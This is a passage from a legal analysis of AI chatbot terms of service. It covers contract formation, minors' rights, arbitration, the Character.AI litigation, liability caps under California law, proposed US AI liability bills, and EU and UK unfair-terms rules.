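Unconscionability matters only if the user and the company have a contract. In January 2020 Katherine Chabolla paid $39 for a one-month trial of ClassPass, which sells access to gyms and fitness classes. The subscription was to renew at $79 a month. ClassPass paused her payments when the pandemic closed the gyms and resumed them about a year later. She sued, and the company tried to compel arbitration under its terms of use. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a Ninth Circuit panel held, two to one, that she had never agreed to those terms.

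The judges applied a rule that a website must give reasonably conspicuous notice of its terms, and the user must do something that unambiguously shows agreement. ClassPass mentioned its terms on three screens. On the first, the notice was in small grey type below a button for Facebook users, where someone signing up by email had little reason to look. On the second, the notice stated that users agreed to the terms "by signing up", but the only button was labelled "Continue". On the third, the words "I agree" appeared above a button labelled "Redeem now", with no explanation that pressing it meant agreeing.

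The dissenting judge, Jay Bybee, thought three notices and three clicks were enough. Two months later the same court refused to enforce the terms of the website JustAnswer for similar reasons, though Fenwick's *Ninth Circuit Reinforces Stricter Standards for Online User Agreements* reports that one judge urged it to reconsider its approach. Then, in April 2026, ClassPass won *Blackburn v. ClassPass*, where the trial judge held that a customer who had joined through Facebook in 2019 had agreed to the terms. According to *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass’ TOS Formation* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the outcome seemed to depend on tiny differences between the screens, and the judge cited no evidence of what consumers understand.

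Notice rules do little to limit what the terms contain. The majority in *Chabolla* noted that ClassPass could easily have fixed one of its problems by telling users that clicking the button meant accepting the terms. An AI company can do the same, or make users tick a box, and keep every harsh clause. Courts routinely enforce terms accepted through a tick box.

A teenager can also reject a chatbot's terms, including the cap, without showing that any of them are unfair, because contracts with people under 18 are generally voidable. But a minor cannot keep the benefits of a contract while rejecting its burdens. In a 2015 case against Facebook, the Ninth Circuit ruled against teenagers who had gone on using the site after they sued.

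Arbitration clauses can make it harder for a minor to get a court to rule on whether a contract is valid. In *Williams v. Moon Active*, decided in December 2025, the terms gave an arbitrator the power to decide whether they were valid. Maatman, Anderson and Bjork (2025), in *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration*, report that a federal judge therefore left the minor's cancellation of "all contracts" to the arbitrator. A court would have had to decide a specific challenge to the clause that gave the arbitrator this power, so the wording of a minor's cancellation letter can determine whether a judge or an arbitrator hears the argument.

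A user may raise several of these objections in one dispute. When a family sued the gaming platform Roblox, the court had to consider whether they had agreed to arbitration, whether the child could cancel that agreement, and whether it was unconscionable. Vedder's *Recent Decision Provides Roadmap to Compel Arbitration of Claims Asserted by Minors* reports that Roblox won on the first point because a notice beside its "Sign Up" button mentioned the arbitration clause.

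Finally, a statute may void a clause however the user accepted it. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code, in *Unlawful Contracts* (2010), bars contracts that excuse someone from responsibility for their own fraud, wilful injury, or breaking the law. A user relying on it need not show surprise or unequal bargaining power, and a company cannot save the clause by displaying it in large type. Section 1668 does not cover ordinary carelessness that breaks no law, so a user may still have to rely on unconscionability to defeat a negligence waiver.

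### Testing a chatbot contract

Suppose a chatbot costs $20 a month. Its terms cap the company's liability at $100, waive claims for negligence and let the company, but not the user, change them at any time. One user cancels, and the company wrongly charges her another $60. Another follows the chatbot's answer about a medicine and spends a week in hospital, at a cost of $80,000. California law applies, and both users ticked a box to accept the terms.

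The tick box makes it hard for either user to deny that there was a contract. To show procedural unfairness, both can point out that they had no chance to negotiate. The company can fairly reply that nobody needs its chatbot the way they need a job, but switching would probably not have helped, since 72 of the 86 AI products that Newman and Sawicki surveyed also cap damages. The users' case is stronger if the cap appears deep in a document that they could open only through a link, or if the company advertised the chatbot as a source of health advice. Without facts like these, a judge would probably find little procedural unfairness, so the terms would have to be very one-sided for the judge to refuse to enforce them.

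The cap does not affect the $60 claim, but it limits the user who went to hospital to recovering at most about 0.1% of her bill. The company can argue that it serves millions of people cheaply, cannot predict every answer and would have to charge more without a cap. These are genuine business reasons, but they justify a cap the company could insure against, perhaps several hundred thousand dollars, far better than one that leaves it paying almost nothing for a serious injury. The argument against the cap is even stronger if the user has to indemnify the company without limit. The user in hospital therefore has a good chance of defeating the cap, though I know of no decision on these facts and a different judge might give more weight to the low price.

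It is harder to predict whether a court will enforce the negligence waiver. California courts often enforce clear waivers in gym contracts, where members expect some risk of injury. Someone asking a chatbot about a medicine has less reason to expect that risk, so a waiver in a linked document may surprise them more. If the court enforces the waiver, striking down the cap will not help the user with a negligence claim.

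The amendment clause will probably survive. California judges have often upheld such clauses because the duty of good faith in every contract limits how a company can use them. Judges would be much less likely to let the company introduce a cap after the user had left hospital and apply it to her existing claim.

### The dispute over Character.AI's terms

A Texas case shows how arbitration could keep judges from ever deciding whether a term is fair. A.F., the mother who told senators about the $100 cap, was one of two parents who sued Character.AI in December 2024 on behalf of their children. In March 2025 the company asked the court to send both children's claims to arbitration, in a motion that A.F. attached to her testimony. The motion deals with where the case should be heard and does not mention the cap, so the public evidence for the $100 figure in these papers is her account.

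Character.AI argued that A.F.'s son had ticked a box accepting its terms when he opened an account on 1 July 2023. The other child, a girl, joined in August 2024 by pressing a button next to a notice of the terms. Under *Chabolla*, her acceptance would be easier to challenge than his, but that decision applied California law, and Character.AI thought Texas law probably governed whether a contract existed. The company also argued that the parents had to arbitrate because they were suing only as their children's representatives.

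The families had tried to cancel whatever agreements the children had made and had also called the terms unconscionable. Character.AI responded that its terms left both questions to the arbitrator, and that federal law, which protects arbitration clauses, required the judge to respect this. If the judge did consider the cancellation, the company argued, it should fail because the children had already used the service and wanted to continue. In their complaint, the families had alleged as evidence of harm that A.F.'s son would return to the app at the first opportunity. The company cited this allegation as evidence that he had not really given up the contract.

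In October 2025 one of the families told the court that it had obtained a partial award in arbitration, according to *Family Cites Arbitration Win In Bid To Lift Stay* (Mealey's, 2025). Three weeks later, *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reported that a magistrate judge had allowed that child's claims to proceed in court. The arbitrator had apparently found that the arbitration clause did not cover them. The family's win concerned only the scope of that clause and did not establish that the cap was unfair or that a teenager could cancel the terms. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, agreed to settle lawsuits by families in several states, including Texas, so a court ruling on the cap is unlikely.

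A judge who had reached the $100 cap would have had stronger grounds to strike it out than if the user had been an adult. A.F. testified that Apple's app store rated the app as suitable for ages 12 and over, so Character.AI could expect children to accept its terms. She also said her son had needed psychiatric hospital care and was living in a treatment centre, and $100 looks like no remedy for the cost of that care. Character.AI said the claims had no legal merit, and it could have argued that nobody foresaw such injuries when he joined in 2023.

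The arbitration clause was harder to challenge as unconscionable than the cap. It let users go to small-claims court and had a notice near the top of the terms. It also applied to claims by both sides, which avoided one of the objections that succeeded in *Armendariz*, where only the employees had to arbitrate. A company can therefore write a fairly even-handed arbitration clause and use it to keep judges from examining a much harsher cap in the same document.

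### What happens to the rest of the contract

When a judge finds a clause unconscionable, the company will usually ask the court to sever that clause and enforce the rest of the contract. In Ramirez v. Charter Communications, the California Supreme Court found three parts of Charter's arbitration agreement with its employees unconscionable. The agreement sent the claims employees were likely to bring to arbitration while exempting many of Charter's own, shortened the time for filing some claims, and let Charter recover legal fees where California's discrimination law would not allow it. The court accepted the agreement's limits on gathering evidence. It then had to decide whether Charter could still enforce the rest of the agreement.

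The lower courts had given great weight to the number of bad clauses. The Supreme Court rejected any fixed rule based on that number and set out a series of questions. A judge should first ask whether the contract's central purpose is unlawful, in which case the whole contract fails. If the purpose is lawful, the judge asks whether deleting or limiting the bad clauses would cure the problem, because courts may not write new terms to repair the agreement. Even if it would, the judge must consider whether doing so would serve the interests of justice or reward a company that had set out to gain an unfair advantage.

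The last question lets judges consider deterrence, since a company risks little by overreaching if courts always enforce what is left. A clause that calls for preserving the remainder is evidence of the parties' intent, but it does not bind the judge. Companies such as OpenAI, whose terms call for enforcing any invalid portion as far as the law permits, therefore cannot be sure that California courts will do so.

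Severson's *Arbitration, Defenses To, Unconscionability* reports that when the case returned to the Court of Appeal, the judges refused to save the agreement by deleting its unfair terms, as Charter had wanted. They doubted that deletion could make the agreement even-handed, because it would send more of both sides' claims to arbitration than either had agreed to. They also held that saving the agreement would encourage Charter to impose unfair terms on unwary employees and escape any penalty when one of them objected.

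The consequences would probably be milder for a chatbot company. Charter's agreement existed only to control disputes, so unfair dispute terms could make all of it unenforceable. A chatbot contract mainly exists to provide the chatbot, which is lawful, so a judge could easily remove the $100 cap and leave everything else in place, or keep the cap for billing errors and refuse to apply it to physical injury. Either way, the company would lose only the protection it had claimed against that user. To deter overreaching, a judge would have to strike out other terms as well, such as the rest of the liability section, and *Ramirez* gives only general support for doing so.

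### Judging AI terms one case at a time

Unconscionability is useful for governing AI mainly because judges can apply it to products that no legislature has considered. It has also filled gaps in older fields, such as lending. California limits interest rates only on consumer loans below $2,500, and the lender CashCall made $2,600 loans at rates above 90%. In *De La Torre v. CashCall* (2018), the California Supreme Court held that a judge could still find such a rate unconscionable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* warns companies offering AI shopping agents that a disclaimer placing all responsibility on the user could be challenged as unconscionable.

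This flexibility leads to inconsistent rulings. Another Charter employee, Patterson, challenged the same arbitration agreement as Ramirez, and his trial judge ordered arbitration while hers refused. Appeal courts tolerate some of this variation because they overturn a decision on severance only if the trial judge abused their discretion. Ramirez sued in July 2020, and four years later the parties were still arguing over whether her case belonged in court. Few people with a $2,000 complaint about a chatbot would pursue it for that long without a lawyer working for free.

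A ruling by a state's highest court affects more than the two parties. After *Ramirez*, the law firm Cooley's *3 Notes for Arbitration Agreements After Calif Supreme Court Ruling* (2024) advised companies to remove or revise provisions like Charter's, so some workers who never sued probably got better terms. But most disputes over a chatbot's terms are likely to end in a trial judge's decision (which binds no other judge), an arbitrator's decision (which usually stays private), or a settlement (which decides nothing about the clause).

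Users' rights also depend on where they live and which law the contract selects. Hawaii's courts have refused to apply section 2-302 to a document releasing a personal-injury claim because it did not concern a sale of goods. In many states, though, judge-made versions of the doctrine cover other contracts. The highest courts of Arizona and Washington have held that a term can be unfair enough to be unenforceable even without a procedural defect, a rule more generous to consumers than California's. A company operating nationally can consider these differences when it chooses the law that governs its terms.

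Businesses have a harder time than consumers proving unconscionability because judges expect them to read contracts and look after themselves. One exception is *A & M Produce Co. v. FMC Corporation* (1982), which involved a farming company that bought a machine for sorting produce by weight. The California Court of Appeal held that the seller's warranty disclaimer could be unconscionable even though it met the formal requirements of the state's commercial code. A small travel agency that builds a booking assistant on OpenAI's models could cite the case, since it has no more power than the farm had to renegotiate a standard form. A bank with its own lawyers and a negotiated contract would be unlikely to succeed.

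A person who proves that a term is unconscionable usually gets no money for having been offered it. The *Sales and Leases Outline*, a study guide for law students, describes unconscionability as a defence and not a ground for suing. In a dispute over a chatbot, the user in hospital would sue for negligence or a defective product, and would argue unconscionability if the company relied on its liability cap. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act is a partial exception. It prohibits companies from inserting unconscionable provisions in consumer contracts and allows people who suffer damage as a result to sue. Elsewhere, a company that puts a $100 cap before a million users may well face a challenge from only a handful of them, and the cap will still protect it against everyone who takes the term at face value.

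## Statutes and public-policy rules that void liability waivers

US courts can refuse to enforce a waiver because it is unconscionable, which depends largely on how the company treated the individual customer. They can also refuse under the doctrine of public policy, because of the waiver's effect on the public. A user can win on public-policy grounds even after reading and understanding the terms and paying a fair price.

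The general test is in section 178 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of US contract law that the American Law Institute publishes and judges often follow. A term is unenforceable if legislation makes it so, or if a public policy against such terms clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. In favour of enforcement, the judge considers what the parties justifiably expected, what one of them would forfeit if the term failed, and any special public interest in the term. Against enforcement, according to LibreTexts' *Bargains Made Illegal by Common Law*, the judge considers how strong the policy is, whether refusing enforcement would further it, how serious and deliberate any misconduct was, and how directly the misconduct relates to the term. In a chatbot case, the parties would therefore have to argue about whether AI companies take more care when they cannot rely on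 waivers. Because the policy must "clearly" outweigh the interest in enforcement, the company should win a close case.

Zipursky and Takhshid (2025), in *Consumer Protection and the Illusory Promise of the Unconscionability Defense*, criticise courts that treat unconscionability as the only objection to a waiver. In a 2005 Arkansas case, a landscaper severely injured his spine when a small loader he had rented tipped over on a slope. He said nobody had warned him to use it only on nearly level ground. The majority enforced the rental company's waiver, mainly because he had signed it and the parties' bargaining power was not grossly unequal. The dissenting judge objected that the majority had ignored the consequences of letting companies that rent out dangerous machines escape liability for the injuries they cause.

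Zipursky and Takhshid also give the example of a car buyer with excellent insurance who would happily give up the right to sue for a big discount. The deal might be fair to that buyer, but US law does not allow it, because product liability would have little effect if every manufacturer could avoid it with a standard form. The buyer still loses the discount, so the objection about prices remains. Judges also have to decide which policies count, and freedom of contract is itself a public policy.

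### When a service affects the public interest

The leading case on waivers of negligence is *Tunkl v. Regents of University of California* (1963), in which the California Supreme Court refused to enforce a hospital's release because the contract affected the public interest. Hugo Tunkl signed the release when he entered the University of California's medical centre in Los Angeles in 1956. It freed the hospital from liability for its employees' negligence, as long as it had chosen them with care. He later sued over the treatment that two of its doctors gave him. He had been in great pain and under sedation when he signed, but a jury found that he knew or should have known what the release meant, so the only remaining question was whether a court should enforce such a release.

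The court listed six characteristics of such contracts and held that a contract needs only some of them. The hospital's had all six. A general-purpose AI assistant has some of them:

| Characteristic in *Tunkl* | Does an AI assistant have it? |
|---|---|
| The business is of a type suitable for public regulation | Probably. Several legislatures already regulate chatbots |
| The service is very important to the public and a practical necessity for some people | Disputed |
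| The company offers to serve any member of the public | Yes, usually above a minimum age |
| Because the service is essential, the company has a decisive bargaining advantage | Disputed. Users cannot negotiate, but they may be able to do without it |
| The company uses a standard-form contract and sells no extra protection against its negligence | Yes, for most products |
| The customer's person or property comes under the company's control | Mostly no, unless the assistant can act on the user's accounts |

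Much would depend on whether a court sees the assistant as a necessity. A company would argue that people managed without chatbots until recently and can still ask a doctor or an accountant. The user's best reply is that, under *Tunkl*, a service need only be a necessity for "some members of the public". A blind person who relies on an assistant to read their mail has a much stronger case than someone who uses it to plan parties. But both accept the same terms, so a court would have to decide whether to judge the product as a whole or the particular use. If a company advertises its assistant for health questions, the user can more easily compare it to a clinic.

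Users of an ordinary chatbot would have trouble showing the sixth characteristic, since they decide for themselves whether to follow an answer. It fits AI agents better. Before *Tunkl*, California courts had struck out waivers by a telegraph company, a storage company that held customers' goods, and a bank that mishandled an instruction to stop a payment. An agent that sends messages and spends money for a user does similar work.

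The hospital made two arguments that AI companies might well repeat. First, it argued that it should at least be able to enforce the release against charity patients. The court held that a hospital owes paying and non-paying patients the same care, which would help people on free chatbot plans. Second, the hospital argued that a research hospital provides treatments for which nobody has yet settled the proper standard of care. The court answered that patients must still prove negligence, and that the standard would take the experimental nature of the treatment into account. A developer of a new kind of AI system could make the same argument, but by the court's reasoning it would not justify a waiver.

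Many states adopted some version of the *Tunkl* test over the next two decades. Courts then retreated from the mid-1980s, according to *Contract's Revenge*, a history of liability waivers in the Cardozo Law Review. Some never adopted a clear public-policy test. Others, including California's, kept the test but narrowed it to so few activities that they rarely strike out a waiver. Most states now enforce well-drafted waivers for most activities, but Virginia's courts have long refused to enforce them, and Alaska's still apply *Tunkl* strictly. An AI assistant therefore has a reasonable claim to protection under *Tunkl* as written, but a weaker one under *Tunkl* as courts now apply it.

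Waivers for defective products are a major exception to this retreat. According to *Contract's Revenge*, courts across the country refuse to enforce terms that waive tort liability for defective products. The EU's product liability rules also bar companies from excluding liability by contract. If a US court treats a chatbot as a product, as one did for some claims against Character.AI, the user may not need *Tunkl* to void a waiver.

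### Liability that Californian companies cannot limit

Section 1668 of California law bans contract terms that exempt a company from responsibility for fraud, wilful injury or breaking the law. Until recently it was unclear whether the ban also applied to a term that only limits liability, for example by capping it at $100.

In *New England Country Foods, LLC v. VanLaw Food Products, Inc* (2025), the California Supreme Court decided whether a contract can limit damages for wilful injury. New England Country Foods had sold barbecue sauce to the grocery chain Trader Joe's since 1999 and later hired VanLaw to make it. Their contract ruled out damages for lost profits and capped other damages. New England sued for $6 million, alleging that VanLaw had secretly offered to copy the sauce and sell it directly to Trader Joe's, which then ended its relationship with New England. A federal trial judge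 dismissed the case because the contract limited damages without removing all liability, and the Ninth Circuit asked the state court whether section 1668 allowed that.

The court held that the section does not let a contract limit damages for willful injury. The section covers contracts that exempt someone "directly or indirectly", and a company that pays less than the law would otherwise require has escaped part of its responsibility. The judges did not think the legislature meant to let parties "privately negotiate how much they are willing to pay to inflict willful injury". VanLaw argued for a case-by-case approach because both sides were businesses that had bargained over the terms, but the court rejected it. The ruling therefore applies to a contract between OpenAI and a large bank as well as to a consumer contract.

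Users usually claim that an AI company was careless, though, and the court did not change the rule for ordinary negligence. A waiver of liability for negligence is void only if the contract affects the public interest under *Tunkl*. The court also noted general agreement that courts treat damages caps and full waivers alike, so the same test probably determines whether a cap on negligence damages is valid. Section 1668 does not apply to a plain breach of contract, even a deliberate one, although a limit on damages for such a breach could still be unconscionable.

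In California, then, what a company can limit depends on what it did wrong:

| What the company did | Can its terms limit what it owes? |
|---|---|
| Only broke a promise in the contract | Yes, unless the limit is unconscionable |
| Was careless | Yes, unless the contract affects the public interest or the limit is unconscionable |
| Was grossly negligent | Generally no |
| Violated a statute | It cannot exclude all damages; the law on caps is less settled |
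| Committed fraud or wilful injury | No |

The row on gross negligence comes from a case against the City of Santa Barbara, in which the California Supreme Court held in 2007 that people who sign up for sports or recreation generally cannot release an organiser in advance from liability for gross negligence. The later sauce decision describes this as a categorical rule that applies regardless of the service or the parties' bargaining power.

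These distinctions would affect the case of the user who was hospitalized after following a chatbot's answer about a medicine. If she can prove only that the company should have tested the system better, the $100 cap may apply. If the company had ignored dozens of reports of dangerous answers about that medicine, she could argue that it was grossly negligent, and the cap would probably fail. The rule gives companies a reason to respond to reports of harm. It might also discourage some from collecting such reports, although a court could hold that refusing to look for known dangers was itself grossly negligent.

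New safety laws may widen the protection, because section 1668 covers negligent violations of law as well as deliberate ones. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for handling content about suicide and self-harm, and anyone injured by a violation can sue. An operator probably could not exclude all damages for carelessly breaking that law. In a 2003 case about a health plan, a California appeal court refused to enforce a term that excluded all damages for breaking a statute, but left open whether a milder limit might be enforceable. The Supreme Court's broad reading of "exempt" in the sauce case suggests that a $100 cap would be unenforceable too, though that decision concerned only wilful injury.

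### Why a legislature would name the clause

A court can apply a general rule like section 1668 to a new kind of term only after someone sues. Legislatures sometimes void a specific kind of term by statute instead, so companies can remove it without waiting for a test case. Georgia, for example, voids many indemnities in engineering, architecture and surveying contracts (Justia, *2021 Georgia Code*, 2021).

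The US Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 is a good model because it deals with contract terms that did most of their harm outside court. ZwillGen's *Protecting the Right to Criticize* (2017) describes standard-form terms that banned criticism, fined customers who posted bad reviews, or gave the business copyright in reviews so that it could have them removed from other websites. A customer who believed such a term would stay quiet, so there would be no lawsuit in which a judge could strike it out.

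The Act voids these terms in standard-form contracts. It also prohibits businesses from offering contracts that contain them, as Aaron Hall's *Provisions Banning Negative Reviews are Void* explains, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the states can enforce that prohibition. The FTC warns that including an illegal term could lead to enforcement even if the business never uses it against a customer, and that knowing violations can bring financial penalties. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC Ups Consumer Review Fairness Act Enforcement* (2019), the first three cases the FTC brought solely under the Act ended in proposed settlements that required the companies to tell customers the terms in their existing contracts were void.

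A liability waiver can likewise persuade an injured user not to complain. But a ban on reviews serves hardly any purpose that the law should protect, while a liability cap sometimes serves one, as when a company sets the cap at an amount it can insure. A legislature that models a waiver law on the Act therefore has to decide whether to ban every limit on liability or only unreasonable ones.

### What three AI bills would void

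California came close to enacting such a rule for the largest AI models. In August 2024 its legislature passed the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), or SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties from a chemical weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage. Section 22606(c)(1) would have voided contract terms designed to waive a developer's liability for violating the act, shift that liability to customers, or obstruct the act's enforcement. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

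Two bills in Congress take up the idea. The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), S. 2937, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create federal liability for harm from AI systems and restrict the terms that companies can use to avoid it. The *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), S. 2367, from Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, addresses the misuse of personal data. Congress has enacted neither. Modern Action, a website that explains legislation, lists referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee as the latest action on S. 2367.

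| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | AI LEAD Act | S. 2367 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train, and of some costly modified versions | Developers and deployers of almost any AI system | Anyone who exploits personal data or individuals' copyrighted work without consent |
| Terms it voids | Terms that waive liability under the act, obstruct its enforcement or shift it to customers | Terms that waive rights, bar a forum or procedure, or unreasonably limit liability | Arbitration clauses, class-action waivers and other limits on going to court |
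| Liability behind the rule | Violations of the act's safety duties | Careless design, poor warnings, broken warranties and dangerous defects | Misuse of data, including to train generative AI |
| Who can sue | Mainly the state attorney general | Federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes | Individuals, alone or as a class |
| Result of including a banned term | The term is void | The term is unenforceable, and its inclusion is a ground for suing | The term is void |

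SB 1047 would have given the public less than its broad wording suggests. Customers could not have sued under its safety provisions, and their waivers could not have bound the attorney general. Its ban on shifting liability would have mattered more. A first violation that caused injury or property damage could have brought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to $10 million for a $100 million training run. The developer could not have used an indemnity to recover that penalty from, for example, a travel agency with a booking assistant built on the model. It could presumably still have bought insurance, since an insurer takes on liability in exchange for a premium, not access to the model.

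The same section would have let a court hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to avoid paying. A developer could not have limited what victims could collect by putting its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets. This would have helped when harms were larger than one company could pay for, but only up to the assets of the whole group.

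The AI LEAD Act would do much more for users because it creates claims for them and protects those claims from waivers. Its definition of harm includes financial injury, so the ChatGPT user who lost $20,000 after a wrong answer could sue for that loss, but would have to prove a defect, careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken warranty. The hotel owner whose listing disappeared could sue too, since a victim does not need a contract with the developer. The Act defines an AI system to include software that uses "statistical or symbolic models" to help make decisions, which probably covers a simple credit-scoring program. This broad definition avoids most arguments about which products count as AI, but it would extend the new liability and its costs to much of the software industry.

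Section 201 of the AI LEAD Act prohibits language that "waives any right, proscribes any forum or procedure, or unreasonably limits liability". It bans all waivers of rights but only unreasonable limits on liability. A $100 cap on liability for a serious injury would surely be unreasonable, while a cap of several million dollars that a bank negotiated with a developer might not be. An exclusion of lost profits is harder to classify, because a user would say it waives the right to those damages and the company would call it a reasonable limit.

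"Proscribes" means forbids, so the bill would cover a class-action waiver, which forbids a procedure. A term that sends every case to Northern California effectively forbids every other court, though it isn't worded as a prohibition. The bill is probably also meant to cover arbitration clauses, but it does not mention the Federal Arbitration Act, which protects them, and the Supreme Court expects Congress to be clear when it overrides that law. S. 2367 expressly mentions the Act. It would also have a judge decide whether an arbitration clause is valid, even if the contract leaves that decision to the arbitrator. Such a delegation was one of the obstacles families faced in the Character.AI dispute.

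Section 201 does not mention indemnities. Because an indemnity takes no rights from the victim, a developer could argue that it may still demand repayment from a deployer. Colorado bans certain indemnities in AI contracts. Under the AI LEAD Act, a deployer that pays for a developer's fault has a right to recover the money, and a contract that waived this right would be unenforceable.

S. 2367 would probably restrict damages caps less, but its consent rules are stricter. It would void any agreement to "waive, limit, or preclude" an individual's right to sue in court, which covers a complete waiver of a claim under the bill but probably not a cap on damages. A successful claimant would be entitled to at least $1,000, so a $100 cap, if a court enforced it, would remove 90% of the minimum. A company could not rely on consent that it had required as a condition of service if it used the data for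 more than the service reasonably needed. Consent to sharing data with third parties would have to be separate from the terms of service, and a link to a privacy policy would not be enough.

Of the three bills, only the AI LEAD Act makes it unlawful to include a banned liability term. Under section 301, an individual, a class or an attorney general could sue over the term itself. Durbin and Hawley's summary of the bill lists section 201 alongside the liability provisions as a basis for such a suit. A person who had only received the terms might struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require, so attorneys general would probably bring most of these cases. The US Attorney General could also seek civil penalties, but the bill sets no amount. A company with millions of users therefore could not tell from the bill whether keeping a liability cap in its contract risked a penalty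 of $1,000 in total or $1,000 per user.

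## Mandatory terms that a contract cannot remove

A statute that voids a liability waiver can be a single sentence, because other law already covers the loss. If a court strikes out a chatbot company's waiver of negligence claims, the judge applies negligence law to decide how careful the company had to be and how much it owes. Writing a new duty into a contract takes more work. For example, voiding a clause that reads "we keep no logs" would not make a company's AI agents record what they do, since no general rule requires logs. The legislature has to create that duty and decide which actions the agents must record, how long the company must keep the records and who may see them.

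It matters much less whether a rule is worded as a ban. "No company may exclude its liability for defects" and "every company is liable for defects, whatever its contract says" have the same effect if the law already imposes that liability, but the wording may affect public support. When *Do People Like Mandatory Rules?* (Zamir and Katz, 2020) tested both kinds of wording, laypeople tended to prefer the positive one.

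### What replaces a void term

Many mandatory rules forbid only terms that go too far, so a judge who strikes out such a term needs something to replace it. *A Theory of Mandatory Rules* (Zamir and Ayres, 2020) compares the three options from the $30,000 charge example: the ordinary default rule, the harshest version that the law allows, and a penalty that strongly favours the customer.

The choice affects how much a company gains by overreaching. Suppose a chatbot company caps its liability at $100, although the law allows no cap below $5,000. The chatbot's mistakes cost 1,000 customers $20,000 each, and without a cap the company would be liable for all of these losses. With a lawful $5,000 cap, it would pay $5 million. With the $100 cap, most customers accept $100 and a few go to court.

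| What replaces the $100 cap | Payment to each customer who challenges it | Total cost if 5% challenge it | Share of challengers at which a lawful cap is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harshest lawful version | $5,000 | $345,000 | Never |
| Ordinary default rule | $20,000 | $1,095,000 | More than about 25% |
| Penalty of three times the loss | $60,000 | $3,095,000 | More than about 8% |

The last column shows the average payment under each of the two caps. Under the default rule, if a share p of customers challenge the cap, the average payment is 100(1 − p) + 20,000p, which reaches $5,000 when p is about 25%.

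Zamir and Ayres think trimming the cap to $5,000 is rarely appropriate because, legal costs aside, the company cannot lose by overreaching. They think the default rule is probably the fairest of the three but a weak deterrent, because a company that loses in court is no worse off than if it had written no clause. A penalty deters more, and they suggest it should grow with the company's expected gain.

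One proposal would do this by subtracting the excess from the legal maximum. If a contract charges a customer $25,000 where the law allows at most $15,000, the company could collect only $5,000. The penalty for a small excess is oddly light. A charge of $16,000 would shrink to $14,000, which is still more than the $10,000 the company would get under ordinary law in this example.

The share of customers who go to court probably also depends on what replaces the void term. Katz and Zamir ran five studies with 2,089 people, including 325 legal practitioners. Participants were more willing to challenge an excessive term when a penalty would replace it than when a court would only trim it, even when the sum in dispute was the same. Laypeople nevertheless thought a third option, replacing the term with the default rule, was the most appropriate. The disputes were imaginary and participants knew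 the law, so the studies are weak evidence of how many real customers would find out that a cap was void.

Penalties are hard to justify when the company could not have known that its term was unlawful. This can happen under unconscionability, where two judges can disagree about the same clause, but not under a statute that bans any cap below $5,000. A court can also refuse to enforce the whole contract, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court did in 2001 with a lease that included a prohibited clause. This would often be a poor remedy for a chatbot user, who would lose the service along with the cap.

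Zamir and Ayres also think that when a term is found invalid, the company should not be able to adjust the rest of the deal, for instance by charging more, if it knew or should have known that the term was invalid and the customer did not. They add that where the purpose of such a rule is deterrence, the parties should not be able to contract out of it. On that view, a court should ignore OpenAI's request to enforce an invalid portion "to the maximum extent permissible".

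### Unfair terms in Europe

EU Directive 93/13, adopted in 1993, covers terms in consumer contracts that the parties did not individually negotiate. Separate EU and UK rules cover terms between businesses. Under the directive, a term is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in the parties' rights and obligations to the consumer's detriment. Unlike in California, the consumer need not separately prove surprise or pressure. An unfair term does not bind the consumer, but the rest of the contract stays in force if it can work without that term. The fairness test does not apply to the price or the main subject of the contract if the wording is plain, so a user could not rely on the test to get a cheaper subscription.

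An annex lists terms that may be unfair, including those that limit a business's liability for a consumer's death or injury, let the business change the contract without a valid reason stated in it, or make it harder for the consumer to go to court. Most of the AI contracts that Newman and Sawicki studied contain a term similar to at least one of these. The list is only indicative, so a judge may still find a listed term fair in its context.

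The leading decision on trimming is *Banco Español de Crédito* (C-618/10), from 2012. Joaquín Calderón Camino had borrowed €30,000 from a Spanish bank to buy a car, at 7.95% interest, with 29% on late payments. He missed instalments, and the bank asked a court to order payment. He had not objected to the 29% rate, but the judge struck it out and substituted 19%. The EU's Court of Justice, which interprets EU law for national courts, held that a judge who has the necessary facts must be able to consider whether a consumer term is unfair even if the consumer has not raised the point. It also held that the judge may not rewrite an unfair term, because that would weaken the deterrent against using such terms.

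So the lower court was right to examine the rate but should not have replaced it with 19%. Under the same ruling, a judge who finds a €100 liability cap in a chatbot's terms unfair must drop the cap and apply national law to determine what the user recovers. A US judge has more freedom to narrow the cap instead.

The Court of Justice later allowed one exception, under which a judge may fill the gap from national law if the contract cannot survive without the term and its collapse would seriously hurt the consumer. Polish courts have faced this question in large numbers of mortgage cases. Outside this exception, the rule can be severe. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that Dexia, a finance company that had used an unfair compensation clause in Dutch investment contracts, could not fall back on the compensation that ordinary Dutch law would have given it, which amounts to a penalty. Removing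 a liability cap has a less severe effect, because the default rule already favours the user.

The UK kept similar rules after leaving the EU. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 uses almost the same fairness test, and section 71 requires judges to consider it even if neither party raises it, provided they have enough material. Section 65 bars a business from using a consumer contract or notice to exclude or restrict its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, however prominent the wording. If the user who followed a chatbot's answer about a medicine lived in Leeds, neither the waiver nor the cap would limit her negligence claim, and she would not need to argue that a chatbot is a necessity, as she might under *Tunkl*. A cap on purely financial losses is more likely to be enforced, because it has to satisfy only the fairness test and some minimum rules on refunds.

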